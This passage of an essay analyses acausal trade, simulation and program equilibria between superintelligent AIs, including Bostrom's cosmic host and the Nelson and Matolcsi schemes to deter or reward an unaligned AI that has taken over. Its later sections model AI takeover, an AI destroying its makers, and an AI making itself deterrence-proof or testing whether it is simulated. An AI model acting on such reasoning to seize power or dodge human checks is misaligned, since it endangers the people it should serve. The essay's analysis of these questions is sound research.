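The problem is milder for endless space with a single set of laws, where averaging over larger and larger spheres gives a natural answer. Cosmologists already rely on such averages. Tegmark explains that when they reject a model of the universe with 99.9 per cent confidence, they mean that fewer than one region in a thousand would look like ours if the model were true. Quantum branches have a standard weight, the square of a quantity called the amplitude, but mathematical universes have nothing comparable.

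An infinite universe also affects which goals give an AI a reason to act. If infinitely many paperclips already exist, making more will not change the total, so an AI that compared only totals would have no reason to make any. An AI that wants paperclips only within its reach avoids this problem, because its reach is finite. One that wants them everywhere could try to increase their average density. No single AI could change the density of an infinite space, but infinitely many AIs making similar decisions could. Oesterheld, who assumes finite numbers in his calculations, is unsure whether this combined influence makes the problem of infinite value easier or harder. He expects that a solution would not change most of his conclusions.

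### Why trading partners need compatible measures

Two AIs might settle on different measures. Turchin and colleagues propose weighting a mind by the energy its computation uses. They argue that one could slice a computer running a mind into two thinner computers, each running the same mind on half the energy, so a simple count of minds would be arbitrary. An AI that accepted this would give less weight to efficiently simulated minds than an AI that counted every mind equally. The two could then disagree about how much a deal was worth, even if they agreed on every physical fact.

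In the earlier example, paperclip maximisers and staple maximisers could each give up one unit of their own product to make three of the other's. Now suppose the two live in different kinds of region. A paperclip maximiser still has to set its own kind's losses against the staple maximisers' contributions. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to the staple regions. If everyone cooperates, it expects to gain

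$$3w - (1 - w) = 4w - 1$$

which is positive only if $w$ is more than a quarter. The same holds for the staple maximisers and the weight they give to the paperclip regions.

| Weights the AIs use | Gain to paperclip maximisers | Gain to staple maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| Both give each kind of region 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Each gives its own kind of region 70% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both give the paperclip regions 90% | −0.6 | 2.6 |
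| Each gives its own kind of region 90% | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the second row, the AIs disagree about the weights but still gain. In the third, they agree, but the deal is too generous to the staple maximisers. If only one in ten paperclip maximisers contributed, both sides would be slightly better off. In the last row, any change of terms that satisfied one side would make the deal worse for the other, so AIs that each weight their own surroundings this heavily have no reason to trade.

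### Bostrom's cosmic host

In a 2024 draft paper written as an outline, Bostrom asks how we should build superintelligent AI if much more advanced civilisations already exist. He calls them the cosmic host, which he defines as the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host could include distant civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the people or AIs running a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, since endless space, a multiverse or the truth of the simulation hypothesis would each be enough.

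The host may care what happens in regions it does not control, and Bostrom describes how it might influence them. A member of the host could do something in its own region that a distant agent would like, but only if it predicts, from its model of that agent, that the agent will act as the host wishes. An agent that understood this would have a reason to comply. This is acausal trade through mutual prediction, though Bostrom does not say whether the host would need simulations to model such agents.

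Members of the host could use the same kind of reasoning to coordinate with one another, and might arrive at shared norms. Bostrom argues that we would have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect those norms and to build AIs that respect them. He suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could work out the norms and would have the power to follow them. The host may therefore object to delays that greatly increase the chance that we never build one, but object less to short pauses that end by themselves.

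Bostrom thinks a new AI's willingness to cooperate probably matters more to the host than what the AI wants. Human values may suit the host because they are easy to satisfy. Most of us would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one per cent chance of 100. If unaligned AIs tend to want unlimited resources, the host might prefer us to solve alignment. But if nearly all unaligned AIs wanted the same thing, and the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might prefer us to fail.

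He qualifies most of this heavily, saying that the members of the host might be in conflict and have no common norms. He finds it very unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would make its character more or less agreeable to them. He also says he has not tried to weigh every relevant consideration.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on LessWrong, breaks the argument into five assumptions that build on one another. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense we would recognise, at least some must coordinate across vast distances, and those that do must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 per cent.

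According to the critique, advanced civilisations might also not want influence over others. They might hide, avoid interfering on principle, or stay mostly inactive for billions of years until the universe is cooler and computation more efficient. Very different minds might also be too weakly correlated, and too hard to model, for norms to form without contact. Finally, Bostrom's advice to be humble has little practical use unless we can find out what the norms require.

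The self-interested reason to obey the host also depends on an AI's goals. A paperclip maximiser that cared only about its own region, and was sure that no member of the host controlled it, would have no such reason.

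## Whether acausal trade gives a reason to simulate

An AI that trades acausally has to produce something its partners want, and it can't ask them what that is. Richard Ngo suggested that civilisations might simulate one another to find out. He began with a puzzle about our own position. We seem to live at the "hinge of history", a short period in which a civilisation's choices fix its long-term future, yet far more people could live after that period than during it. Simulations of the hinge would explain why we find ourselves there if they contained a large share of all future minds, but someone would need a reason to run that many. Ngo's candidate was trade. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

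1. An acausal trader has to know what its partners value.
2. A civilisation's lasting values take shape around the time it builds advanced AI.
3. Simulating that period is the best way to find out what those values will be.
4. The gains from trade justify spending a significant share of a civilisation's resources on such simulations.

Some readers rejected the puzzle of why we are in such a surprising position. They argued that a world chess champion could be just as surprised to hold a title that only one person in billions can have, but somebody has to hold it. If they are right, we have less reason to think we are simulated. The argument about traders still stands, because an AI's reasons to simulate don't depend on how surprising our position is.

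Another reader raised the objection that biology might settle a species' values, but replied that technological societies may be full of patterns that stop holding once people notice them. A trader might therefore have to simulate the whole history to see which values win. The same reader doubted the fourth premise, arguing that hinge periods are miserable to live through, so a good arrangement between traders would simulate as few as possible, and that a few should be enough.

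A trader could use simulations to estimate how common each set of values is among its possible partners, or to check whether a particular partner would keep its side of a bargain. To estimate values, it can stop simulating a civilisation once that civilisation's lasting values are in place, but to check whether a partner would reciprocate, it has to predict a decision by the superintelligence that the civilisation builds.

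### What evidential cooperation requires an AI to know

Treutlein's bargaining model of ECL sorts agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances. If there are very many agents and their contributions simply add up, an agent of type $t$ can expect

$$EU_t \approx (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\, u_{t',t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, and $p(t' \mid t)$ is the probability an agent of type $t$ assigns to any other agent being of type $t'$. The last term is how much an agent of type $t'$ does for the goals of type $t$. So the AI needs to know how common each type is, what it wants and what it can make, but doesn't need to identify any individual partner. Doubts about whether a type reasons similarly have the same effect as making that type rarer.

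Uncertainty about the shares does not in itself harm trade. An AI that thinks a type's share is equally likely to be 20 or 40 per cent can act as if it were 30. Disagreement between the types about the shares is more harmful. In two of Treutlein's examples, two types with equal resources can each work on either type's goal, with diminishing returns, and they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. The table applies his formulas to three cases in which each type thinks the other is as common as itself or rarer. With square-root returns, quadrupling the resources doubles the value. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value.

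| Probability each type gives to another agent being of the other type | Gain from trade, square-root returns | Gain from trade, logarithmic returns on a billion units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

Both types can gain substantially from trade even when one is rare, as long as both know which one is rare. In Treutlein's square-root model, if both types agree that one makes up three quarters of all agents, the common type gains about 23 per cent and the rare type about 55 per cent. If each believes that it is the common one, each gains only 5 per cent.

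This suggests a use for simulation that Ngo's argument leaves out. Before an AI simulates anyone, its best evidence about other civilisations is the one that built it, so every kind of AI may at first overestimate how common its own kind is. Surveys of simulated civilisations would bring the AIs' beliefs closer together, provided other kinds of AI ran them too, but would not settle disagreements about how to weight different parts of the multiverse.

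An AI may gain little from knowing more than its trading partners. Treutlein proves that cooperators reach an outcome that can't be improved for everyone at once only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of goals. If most traders set their weights from rough estimates, an AI with a far more precise survey has to work out those estimates, or it will maximise a slightly different sum from everyone else.

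Knowing what a type can contribute also matters, because traders may do better without some partners. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents would get 3 units each without trading. Two of them can help everyone, but the third can do little for the others. The Nash bargaining solution gives the two useful agents 4.33 units each and the third 5.67. The useful agents would get 5 each by trading only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the larger deal. An AI that had simulated many civilisations would have a better idea of which kinds end up with something to offer.

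### When the shares change what the AI makes

An AI might set aside some steel for its partners, each of whom wants either staples or pins. Under the compromise, the AI values each product by the share of partners who want it. It thinks the share who want staples is equally likely to be 30 or 60 per cent. A ton of steel makes three crates of staples or two crates of pins.

| Share of partners who want staples | Value of a ton made into staples | Value of a ton made into pins |
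|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Either, at equal odds | 1.35 | 1.1 |

Without a survey, the AI makes staples and produces an average value of 1.35 per ton. A survey lets it switch to pins if the share is 30 per cent, which raises the average to 1.6. The extra value goes to its partners, so the AI gains only if its decision to do a survey is evidence that similar AIs also do surveys and therefore direct their help towards its goal more accurately.

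If the AI's factories instead get either ten crates of staples or one crate of pins from each ton, staples are the better choice whenever more than about 9 per cent of partners want them. The AI then makes staples whatever the survey finds, so the survey is worth nothing to it.

Acausal trade is most profitable when agents differ greatly in what they are well placed to make, and in those cases the exact share of agents holding each value system tends to matter least. With diminishing returns, however, the AI would divide its resources between products, and any change in its estimate of the shares would alter the division somewhat. A survey of simulated civilisations might also reveal a value system that the AI had never considered and could satisfy using very few resources.

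Even where the shares matter, the AI may not need many runs. About 40 accurate, independent runs would distinguish a share of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent roughly 97 times in 100. The result applies to all the resources the AI ever devotes to partners, so a larger territory doesn't require a proportionally larger survey. Rare values take many more runs to measure, but a type that makes up a millionth of all agents also gets only about a millionth of the weight.

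I think this makes the fourth premise the weakest part of Ngo's argument. It requires traders to keep simulating long after they know enough to choose well. However, an AI with 100,000 galaxies could rationally devote one to a survey even if the resulting improvement in its trade was worth only 0.001% of everything it owned. If it filled the other galaxies with paperclips, the simulations in that one galaxy could contain most of the minds in its territory.

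### The regress in checking a partner

Unlike ECL, trade through mutual prediction requires an AI to check on its partners. Simulating a civilisation up to the point where it builds a superintelligence would give the simulator the design of a possible partner, but the simulator would still have to predict what that partner does.

Simulating the other agent is the obvious way to predict it, but if A and B each decide this way, their simulations nest endlessly, as described earlier. They also can't both have enough computing power, because one agent can simulate everything another does only if the other uses less computation.

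A partial remedy came up in an online discussion of a different scheme, in which people would simulate an alien civilisation and decide whether to hand the world over to it. One participant observed that simulating a person who thinks they have seen the result of an enormous computation takes little more computation than simulating that person's brain. Similarly, A could show a simulated B a fake report that A cooperates, and in a separate run a fake report that A defects, and see how B responds to each. This works only if B can't tell that the reports are fake, and a superintelligent B probably could.

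### Whether reasoning would do instead

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, argues that simulation is an inefficient way for distant civilisations to reach agreement. They could instead write arguments or proofs about each other, which would take far less computation and need not lead to a regress.

One result he recommends, Payor's Lemma, shows how such an argument can support itself. Let $x$ be the statement "A and B both cooperate", and let $S$ be the statement "if $x$ has a proof, then $x$ is true". Both AIs follow the rule "cooperate if $S$ has a proof", and each knows that the other follows it. Then:

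1. If $x$ is true, $S$ is true as well, because a conditional with a true conclusion is true.
2. Step 1 is pure logic, so anyone with a proof of $x$ can turn it into a proof of $S$.
3. A proof of $S$ makes both AIs cooperate. By step 2, then, if $x$ has a proof, $x$ is true.
4. Step 3 is a proof of $S$, so both AIs cooperate.

Neither AI has to imagine the other imagining it. But A does have to know what B wants and that B follows the rule, and it can't work out the latter by logic alone. Critch's argument is therefore a stronger objection to nested simulations of a partner's decision than to a survey of values.

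Critch suggests that, instead of looking for one partner at a time, an AI could work out what civilisations in general would value and produce that, so that many of them would reward it. It could also help to settle the norms that civilisations follow towards one another. He expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, which outsiders should cross only with consent. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation should not fill another's region with copies of itself uninvited. He thinks moral philosophers have long reasoned in roughly this way without simulating anyone.

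An AI that only has to leave others alone doesn't need to know which things they prefer, but it misses the gains from making those things. One commenter asked why civilisations wouldn't each work out their own values and then merge them all into a single goal. He added that most members of this acausal economy might be unaligned AIs created by accident, which makes it even harder to guess what the economy as a whole would value. Critch replied that merging goals raises its own boundary questions, including how to combine them and what to do about an agent that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. If traders do merge their goals, they have to decide how much weight each one gets, so a survey of those goals becomes useful again.

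### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied a formal version of the reciprocity problem since the 1980s. In it, each player submits a computer program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating uses up one unit and gives the other player three, two copies of this program get two units each. If one player switched to a different program, the other would defect, and the player who switched would get nothing or lose a unit.

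In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains why this arrangement is fragile. Both programs defect if one has an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they match, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players could avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but AIs in different universes can't talk to each other. Looking for superficial signs of goodwill is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words, and the winning program contained the words but defected anyway.

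Programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate are less sensitive to how the programs are written, but they may be unable to find the proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. This is a problem for Critch's proposal if superintelligences still resemble today's AI systems, though they might redesign themselves to be easier to reason about.

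Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that simulates its opponent and still halts. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a 5 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain lasts $1/\varepsilon = 20$ runs on average. The final run cooperates, the run that started it copies that choice, and so on back to the beginning, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so a player who switched to always defecting would average 0.15 units instead of two. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating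 and then copies the opponent's last move.

The two AIs don't have to use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that this program also cooperates with programs that look for proofs.

The simple version fails with three players because the simulations multiply. Each program has two others to simulate, so with a 5 per cent chance of not simulating, each run starts an average of 1.9 new ones. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw random numbers to decide how many levels of simulation to allow. The program then passes altered random numbers to the programs it simulates, so that they allow fewer levels.

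Their most general result requires all the players to share a source of randomness, which AIs without contact lack. But they show that players don't need one when each player's contribution adds to the others'. Treutlein's model makes the same assumption, which suits trade between unreachable regions fairly well. An agent that wants as many staples as possible values a staple in one region equally whatever happens in the others. The assumption fails for an agent that cares about average happiness across the multiverse, for example.

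These results show that mutual simulation need not go on forever, but they assume that each program is given the other's code. A distant AI would have to get its partner's code some other way. Simulating young civilisations could produce plausible candidates, but it could not show which one the AI is dealing with.

### When one player can pay to simulate the other

Running a simulation takes resources, so a trader might prefer to trust its partner instead. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn exactly what the other will do.

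In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it is dishonest, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. Without simulation, the company would probably cheat, so Alice keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose she can pay $7,000 to test the AI in a simulation that it can't distinguish from reality.

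One equilibrium is as bad as before, because Alice expects dishonesty and doesn't test. In the other, the company cheats 7 per cent of the time, and Alice runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

If the test cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, but the company would cheat only one per cent of the time. She has to test often enough to make cheating unprofitable, and that frequency doesn't depend on the cost of the test. So easier simulation may reduce cheating without increasing how often simulations are run.

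Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, there is an equilibrium that makes both players better off. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In some other games, it hurts both players. In one of their examples, two people would profit from starting a business together, but one could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the money. The other person foresees this and refuses to join. This danger doesn't apply to partners in separate universes, because stealing requires contact.

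The trust result carries over to acausal trade only in part. Alice's company chooses the code she will test, so its choice affects what she sees. A distant AI's choice has no effect on anyone's simulation of it, so it would have a reason to behave well for the simulator's benefit only if it used a decision theory such as EDT or FDT. The model also assumes that only one player can simulate, that the simulation is perfect, and that the simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may be hard to meet as AIs grow more capable, and that the simulated agent might not be the one the simulator ends up dealing with.

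Excluding a cheat is also harder without contact. Alice can refuse to deal with one dishonest company. But if an AI makes staples for distant partners, every agent that wants staples anywhere in reality benefits, including those that did nothing in return. The AI can't reward one staple maximiser and punish another, so it again has to estimate a share, this time the share of staple maximisers that reciprocate.

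### When it is better not to know

A simulator can damage its own bargaining position by learning what its partner will do. Kovařík and colleagues give an example where this happens even when simulation uses no resources and is voluntary. A is the player who can simulate, and each cell lists A's payoff and then B's.

| | B plays Left | B plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A plays Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

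Without simulation, A plays Down and B plays Left, so A gets two units and B gets one. If A will simulate B and play its best reply, B can gain by playing Right, because A's best reply is then Up, which gives A one unit and B two. With free simulation, both outcomes are possible in equilibrium. If somebody paid A to simulate, only the outcome that is worse for A would still be possible in equilibrium.

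The same thing can happen in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who sees that the other has locked the steering wheel has to swerve to avoid a crash. An acausal trader that adjusts its terms to whatever it finds in its simulations could likewise attract partners that demand most of the gains.

A more basic problem for ECL is that an agent following EDT loses its reason to cooperate if it already knows what the others will choose, as the postal worker example showed. Treutlein proves the corresponding result in his model. If the agents' actions are independent, the only equilibria are ordinary ones, and if contributions also simply add up, each agent works only for its own goal.

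A rough calculation suggests how quickly the correlation could disappear. Suppose an AI regards every possible share of cooperators among similar AIs as equally likely and treats its own decision as one more example. Before it has simulated anyone, it estimates the share at two thirds if it cooperates and one third if it defects. After it has watched $n$ simulated AIs decide, the difference between the two estimates is only $1/(n+3)$, which is ten percentage points after seven decisions and one point after 97. If cooperation offers ten units for every one given up, the difference must exceed ten points to justify cooperating, so seven observations are enough to remove the AI's reason to cooperate. The correlation would shrink more slowly for an AI that saw itself as unusually similar to the others.

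The simulating AI could avoid the problem by ending the simulation once a civilisation's values are in place, before that civilisation's AI considers acausal trade. It would then learn what a partner wants without observing the partner's decision. Ngo's proposal fits this restriction because it focuses on the hinge of history. But a superintelligence that had studied a thousand young civilisations might be able to infer what their AIs would decide without running them.

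An updateless trader could watch its partners decide and still cooperate, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before running any simulations. In the table above, it would play Down whatever the simulation showed, so B would do best by playing Left. Kovařík and colleagues' results, which assume the simulator always makes its best reply, don't cover such an agent. But B could be just as committed to playing Right, and then both would get nothing.

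Updatelessness also has a drawback when an AI learns about values. Treutlein assumes that traders can commit to a compromise and won't revise it when they learn more about their place in the universe. An AI that committed before its survey might discover that hardly anyone elsewhere could make paperclips, yet it would still have to make staples for them. It could avoid that outcome by waiting for the survey before committing, but so could every other AI whose survey showed that it had little to gain.

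## Simulations run to influence another AI's choice

A simulator might also run simulations to change what other AIs do. Suppose a newly built AI exists in base reality, many copies of it exist in simulations, and none of them can tell which it is. The original then has a reason to act as the simulators would like, in case it is one of the copies. Turchin and colleagues suggested that a simulator might run trillions of singularity simulations for this purpose.

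### Nelson's proposal

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that a public promise to simulate a hostile AI might deter it. He imagined that in 2040 someone accidentally builds an AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and that it is about to turn the Earth into a computer. Somebody in 2007 could promise that, if people build a friendly superintelligence instead, they will ask it to create the hostile AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs and observations, and run it until it is about to decide whether to destroy humankind. The promiser will let the copy finish its calculation if it rewrites itself to be friendly, but will switch it off before it finishes if it attacks. A hostile AI that has read the internet would know about the promise and couldn't be sure that it was the original.

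Nelson chose a calculation as the AI's goal because a calculation finished inside a simulation is as good as one finished outside. A paperclip maximiser might not count simulated paperclips, so it could decide to act as though it is real, since it would have nothing to gain if it were simulated.

Nelson's *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) notes a precedent from 2004, when the philosopher Adam Elga asked what Dr Evil should do on learning that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil would surrender, though he was not entirely comfortable with the result. Nelson suspected Elga himself would not give in.

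Nelson also listed things that could make an AI "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considers whether it is simulated. Its makers might have programmed it to assume that it is real. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. It might also respond by simulating many copies of itself. He thought deterrence had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing, given the stakes.

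A critic later suggested that a hostile AI could protect itself by removing its own ability to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Another participant worked out when this would pay, assuming that the simulators switch off any copy that does it. Let $P_b$ be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it converts the Earth, $P_g$ its chance if it does not, and $P_n$ its credence that it is not simulated. The change pays only if

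$$P_b P_n > P_g$$

If converting the Earth raises the AI's chance of finishing from 95 to 99 per cent, the AI must be about 96 per cent sure that it is not in a simulation for the conversion to be worthwhile.

### Matolcsi's version

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) describes using a reward instead of a threat. He proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of them, the simulators would watch what it does.

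The simulators give the AI ten real planets if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, leaves the humans otherwise unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether it is simulated, the simulators stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to gain from having existed, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the scheme does not count as a threat, which a clever AI might refuse on principle.

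Let $p$ be the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation, $c$ the number of planets it gives up by sparing its makers if it is real, and $r$ the number it receives if it is simulated. If it values each planet equally, it should spare them when $pr > (1-p)c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{c+r}$$

If the AI would give up one planet for a reward of ten, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If it thinks the simulators have only an even chance of delivering the reward, the expected reward falls to five planets and the threshold rises to 1/6.

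The AI's credence depends on how often civilisations like its makers' survive and how many simulations the survivors run. Let $q$ be the share that survive and $n$ the number of simulations each survivor runs, and assume that all the others lose control to an unaligned AI. Then $p = qn/(qn+1-q)$, and the AI should spare its makers when

$$qnr > (1-q)c$$

If only one civilisation in 1,000 survives, each survivor has to offer more than 999 planets in total, which it could do with 100 simulations at ten planets each. Matolcsi accepts that a single simulation offering 1,000 planets would work equally well on an AI that maximises expected value. He would still spread the planets over many simulations, because a less consistent AI may respond more readily to a high probability of being simulated than to a small chance of a huge reward.

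The AI might have to give up more than one planet. The fastest way for it to begin expanding could be to turn the whole Earth into factories, and any delay would put some galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of the resources the AI could reach. For an AI that expected to hold 100,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each, that is up to 100 million stars. The simulators would have to raise the reward in proportion, and he thinks enough people would contribute to offer one part in ten million.

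The AI doesn't need to believe in acausal trade to accept this offer. If it is simulated, sparing the humans causes the simulators to reward it, so even an AI that follows causal decision theory has a reason to comply while it is unsure whether it is simulated. But by the time the simulators can run the simulations, they have already survived, and rewarding the AI has no effect on the worlds where humanity lost. To give the reward, they would therefore have to reason as evidential or updateless agents do, or keep a promise that no longer benefits them.

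Several readers doubted that people today could bind their descendants to such a promise. One compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the fortune.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that clever simulation arguments will not save us. Matolcsi wrote partly to answer him, and the two debated Matolcsi's new version of the argument at length.

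Soares first suggested that whether humanity survives may already be almost settled. If survival now required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go our way, the branches where we survive would have only about one part in $4 \times 10^{22}$ of the measure, and could hardly obtain one star through trade for humans in the other branches. Matolcsi answered that the simulators need not come from a branch that split off today, and could descend from a civilisation that resembled ours 200 years ago and then handled AI better.

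Soares's main objection was that the simulators don't know which AI to simulate. Suppose there are $2^N$ equally likely AIs they might choose. Soares argued that if an AI gives probability $p$ to being real, it should give only about $p \times 2^{-N}$ to being in a simulation, because the simulators would have to pick that exact AI. If $N$ is large, every AI should therefore be almost certain that it is real. The simulators could only make up for this by running about $2^N$ simulations, each of which would use resources.

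Matolcsi replied that the same improbability applies to reality. In his example, half of all civilisations align their AI, and each of these runs two simulations in which an unaligned AI takes over. A new AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. It then learns the strength of its planet's gravity, the number of eyes its makers have and the name of the project's leader. Each fact is improbable, but equally so in a simulation and in reality, so the AI's confidence should stay at two-thirds.

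Soares denied that the facts are equally surprising in both. He compared this to a gas that began compressed in one corner of a chamber and has since filled it. A plausible arrangement of the particles is easy to invent, but almost no invented arrangement would return to the corner if you ran the physics backwards, as the real one would. Simulators who make up a plausible civilisation will likewise spread their guesses over far more possibilities than physical law allows, unless they start from something like the Big Bang.

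So what counts against the simulators is the mismatch between the AIs they simulate and the AIs that really arise. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that real history produces an AI $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the simulators choose it. Information theorists measure the mismatch in bits as

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Each extra bit roughly halves the number of simulated copies that a typical real AI can expect to have. The table shows what the simulators would need if one civilisation survived for every one that failed, an AI gave up one planet for a reward of ten, and AIs could recognise the mismatch. It compares what the simulators would hand over with a territory of 100,000 galaxies, assuming each galaxy has 100 billion stars with one planet each.

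| Mismatch | Simulations per real unaligned AI | Planets paid out | Share of the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.1 | 1 | negligible |
| 10 bits | about 100 | about 1,000 | negligible |
| 30 bits | about 110 million | about 1 billion | one ten-millionth |
| 50 bits | about 110 trillion | about 10<sup>15</sup> | 11% |
| 75 bits | about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 million times the territory |

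Matolcsi argued that a young AI could not make use of the mismatch, since it would know less about the real distribution of civilisations than a superintelligence that controls many galaxies. But suppose real coins always land the same way, though you don't know which way, and simulated coins are fair. One toss is no evidence of whether you are in a simulation, because heads has a 50% chance in both cases. Ten tosses that all land the same way favour reality by 512 to 1. An AI that knows only that simulators make mistakes is like someone who has seen one toss. If it had a long enough record of its world and could spot regularities that the simulators had missed, however, it would have good evidence that it was real.

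Soares also argued that an AI should accept the simplest explanation of what it sees, that it lives in an ordinary branch of the physical universe. Another participant added that a program describing a simulation has to describe the universe and also locate the simulation inside it. Matolcsi answered that a program describing the real Earth has to locate the Earth too. He added that, if necessary, his simulators could let life evolve on real planets under fake stars. Soares admitted that nobody has a proper theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should weigh such explanations, and that his own argument felt like a trick. Neither persuaded the other, and they discussed betting $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges.

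Matolcsi's argument seems stronger than Soares's for an AI that has only just taken over. Soares's objection gets stronger as the AI learns more, which is why the scheme requires the AI to commit itself early. An AI that would rather think first could ignore the deadline, but it would lose the ten planets if it turned out to be simulated.

### Simulators who want opposite things

Some simulators might reward the AI for destroying a civilisation instead of sparing it. If half of them did this and the other half offered an equal reward for sparing it, the AI would have no reason to take either group into account. A similar objection is made to Pascal's wager, which says that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Critics reply that some other god might punish believers.

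The scheme can fail even if the opposing simulators don't balance exactly. Suppose the AI gives 20 per cent credence to simulators who would give it ten planets for sparing its makers, 18 per cent to simulators who would give it ten for destroying them, and 62 per cent to being real, in which case sparing them loses it one planet. Sparing them gains 2 planets on average and loses 1.8 + 0.62 = 2.42, so the AI destroys them. If it gave only 10 per cent to the hostile simulators and 70 per cent to being real, the average loss would fall to 1.7 planets and it would spare them.

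Simulators who offer an AI no reward for sparing the Earth do not change whether sparing it is worthwhile. An AI that wants real planets loses nothing by sparing the Earth in a simulation run only to forecast rivals, because that Earth is not real. Suppose it assigns a 20 per cent probability to being in a simulation whose creators would reward it with 10 planets, 60 per cent to being in a forecasting simulation and 20 per cent to being in the real world. Sparing its makers would then gain it 2 planets on average and lose it 0.2. So even if most simulators are the indifferent forecasters that Miller and Turchin describe, a minority who offer rewards could still give the AI enough reason to spare the Earth.

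The most obvious opponent is the unaligned AI. A reader of Matolcsi's post pointed out that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, which reward young AIs for doing the same. Suppose one civilisation in 100 survives and runs a million simulations, offering the AI in each one ten planets if it doesn't seize the Earth. The other 99 lose to AIs that run their own simulations and give a real planet to any copy that seizes the Earth. These AIs could cancel the survivors' offer with about 101,000 simulations each. If they want paperclips, the payments need not reduce the number made, since a copy with the same goal would use its planet to make more.

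But these simulations would only work on an AI that decides by estimating which of its many copies it is likely to be. A paperclip maximiser could instead choose the policy that leads to the most paperclips overall. Sparing civilisations brings in ten million planets from the survivor and gives up 99 planets in the worlds where the AIs won. The AIs' payments to their own copies just move planets they already own. For this reason, the same reader doubted that the number of simulations should matter, and thought the weaker side could expect a share roughly in proportion to its chance of winning.

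Matolcsi admits that there may be too many possible simulators for the AI to guess what they want, but he thinks this unlikely. There is some reason to expect that more simulators would want an AI to spare its makers than to destroy them. Civilisations that fear losing control of their AIs have an obvious interest in AIs sparing their makers, while few agents would gain anything from the destruction of a civilisation they will never meet. Sparing the makers is also compatible with most other requests, because an AI can leave one planet alone and use the rest of its territory to please whichever other simulators it takes seriously.

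That reasoning would not support a larger request, because other simulators could make rival offers for the rest of the AI's territory and humanity would have to outbid them all. But Matolcsi hopes to get more from an AI that wants only its own survival or some limited achievement. He would guarantee it what it wants if it handed power to an aligned successor, though he concedes that such an AI might prefer to conquer the universe and reward its own copies.

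### Settling terms with an AI that is only a model

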